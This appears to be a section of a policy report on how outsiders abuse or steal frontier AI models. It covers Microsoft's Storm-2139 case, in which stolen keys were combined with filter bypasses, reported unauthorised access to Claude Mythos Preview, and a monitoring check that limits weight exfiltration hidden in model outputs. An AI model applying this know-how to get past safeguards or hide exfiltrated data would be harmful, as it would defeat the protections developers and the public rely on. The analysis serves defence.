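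In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of the people the company was suing: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and alleges that it sold access to the stolen accounts, along with instructions for producing content that Microsoft's safeguards should block. It says some members created the tools, others adapted them and supplied them to users, often at several price levels, and the users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

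These are allegations in a civil case. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says that seizing the group's domains cut off its revenue. It mentions no arrests or judgment in this case, though it lists arrests and prison sentences in some others.

Storm-2139 combined stolen keys with ways around the filters, so cancelling the keys stopped both. Three of the seven users described in the complaint didn't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

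The complaint also shows a weakness in giving trusted customers more freedom. Microsoft lets some approved customers loosen the content filters or turn off abuse monitoring, and someone who stole one of their keys could get the same freedom. Anthropic would face this problem too if it offered its models' strongest biology capabilities only to vetted users.

### Outsiders using Claude Mythos Preview

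When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it meant to offer the model only to selected partners. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly since. Fortune (2026) describes the forum as a Discord chat. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic.

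The report is credible, but it rests mainly on one unnamed person, whose account was supported by documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune, SiliconANGLE and The Next Web all relied on Bloomberg's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. Its statement didn't confirm that the group had used the model, or for how long.

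If Bloomberg's account is right, outsiders could use the model for at least two weeks, but there is no sign that they obtained its weights. Bloomberg's source said the outsiders hadn't used it for cybersecurity. A group planning attacks could have spent those weeks looking for software flaws while Anthropic's partners were trying to fix them. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but each partner or contractor has employees with access, and any one of them could let outsiders in by sharing it.

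### Theft of the weights

Someone who stole a model's weights would escape its safeguards as easily as someone who downloads an open-weight model. They could also see the full probabilities behind every answer, which would make the model more useful for training other models. They would still need suitable hardware to run it. The theft would turn a closed model into an open-weight one only if the thief published the weights. A government that stole them would probably keep them to itself.

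The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises them by the attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most moderate or untargeted efforts by professionals |
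| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

Closed release makes this protection harder in one respect, because the servers that hold the weights must also send large amounts of data to customers. An attacker who controlled such a server could try to hide the weights in the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would really have produced each answer, which leaves little room for hidden data. The time needed to steal the weights this way is

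time = size of the weights / (data sent per day × share that can carry hidden data)

If a one-terabyte model sends out one terabyte of data a day, and all of that data could carry hidden weights, stealing the model would take about a day. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the share of data that could carry hidden weights to less than 0.5 per cent, which would stretch the theft to more than 200 days. By then an open-weight model might have caught up, given the usual lag of two to eight months. But with ten times as much traffic, the theft would take only about 20 days, and the check doesn't stop someone from copying a backup.

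The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Google (2026) said in February that it hadn't observed direct attacks on leading models by advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled and often state-backed hackers. It had seen frequent attempts by private companies to copy models using the models' answers.

### What the outsider keeps

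| What the outsider obtained | How to close the hole | What the outsider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's API key | Cancel the key | Answers already received and anything made with them |
| Use of a withheld model | Cut off the borrowed access | The same, including any software flaws the model found |
| The weights | Prevent another theft; the first is permanent | A working copy of the whole model |

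The first two losses can still do lasting harm. A thief who collected millions of answers could train another model on them, and a single unpatched flaw may be enough to break into a network. Stolen weights are worse because the thief can keep asking new questions. But the weights lose value as other developers catch up, and the thief doesn't get the original developer's next model. A company with enough computing power could slow that decline by training the stolen model further.

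### Why incident counts are too low

GitGuardian's count covers only public code. Companies' internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain exposed credentials, and 28 per cent of incidents begin outside code, for example in workplace chats. But many leaked credentials no longer work. In data from one attack on programmers' computers and automated build systems, GitGuardian found 33,185 different credentials, of which at least 3,760 were still valid when it checked. So the number of leaked keys is a poor estimate of the number of thefts.

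Owners may not find out what a thief did with their key. Brucato notes that Amazon's standard activity log doesn't record questions and answers unless the customer sets up further logging. Microsoft discovered the Storm-2139 thefts after it noticed prohibited content. A thief who asked only for help with ordinary programming would have been harder to spot. Companies have little reason to announce such incidents. The public learned about the use of Mythos Preview from someone who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously for fear of reprisal.

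Weight theft could be the hardest to count, since copying a file leaves the original in place. A company can rule out theft only as far as its records allow, and the most capable attackers are the most likely to leave no trace.
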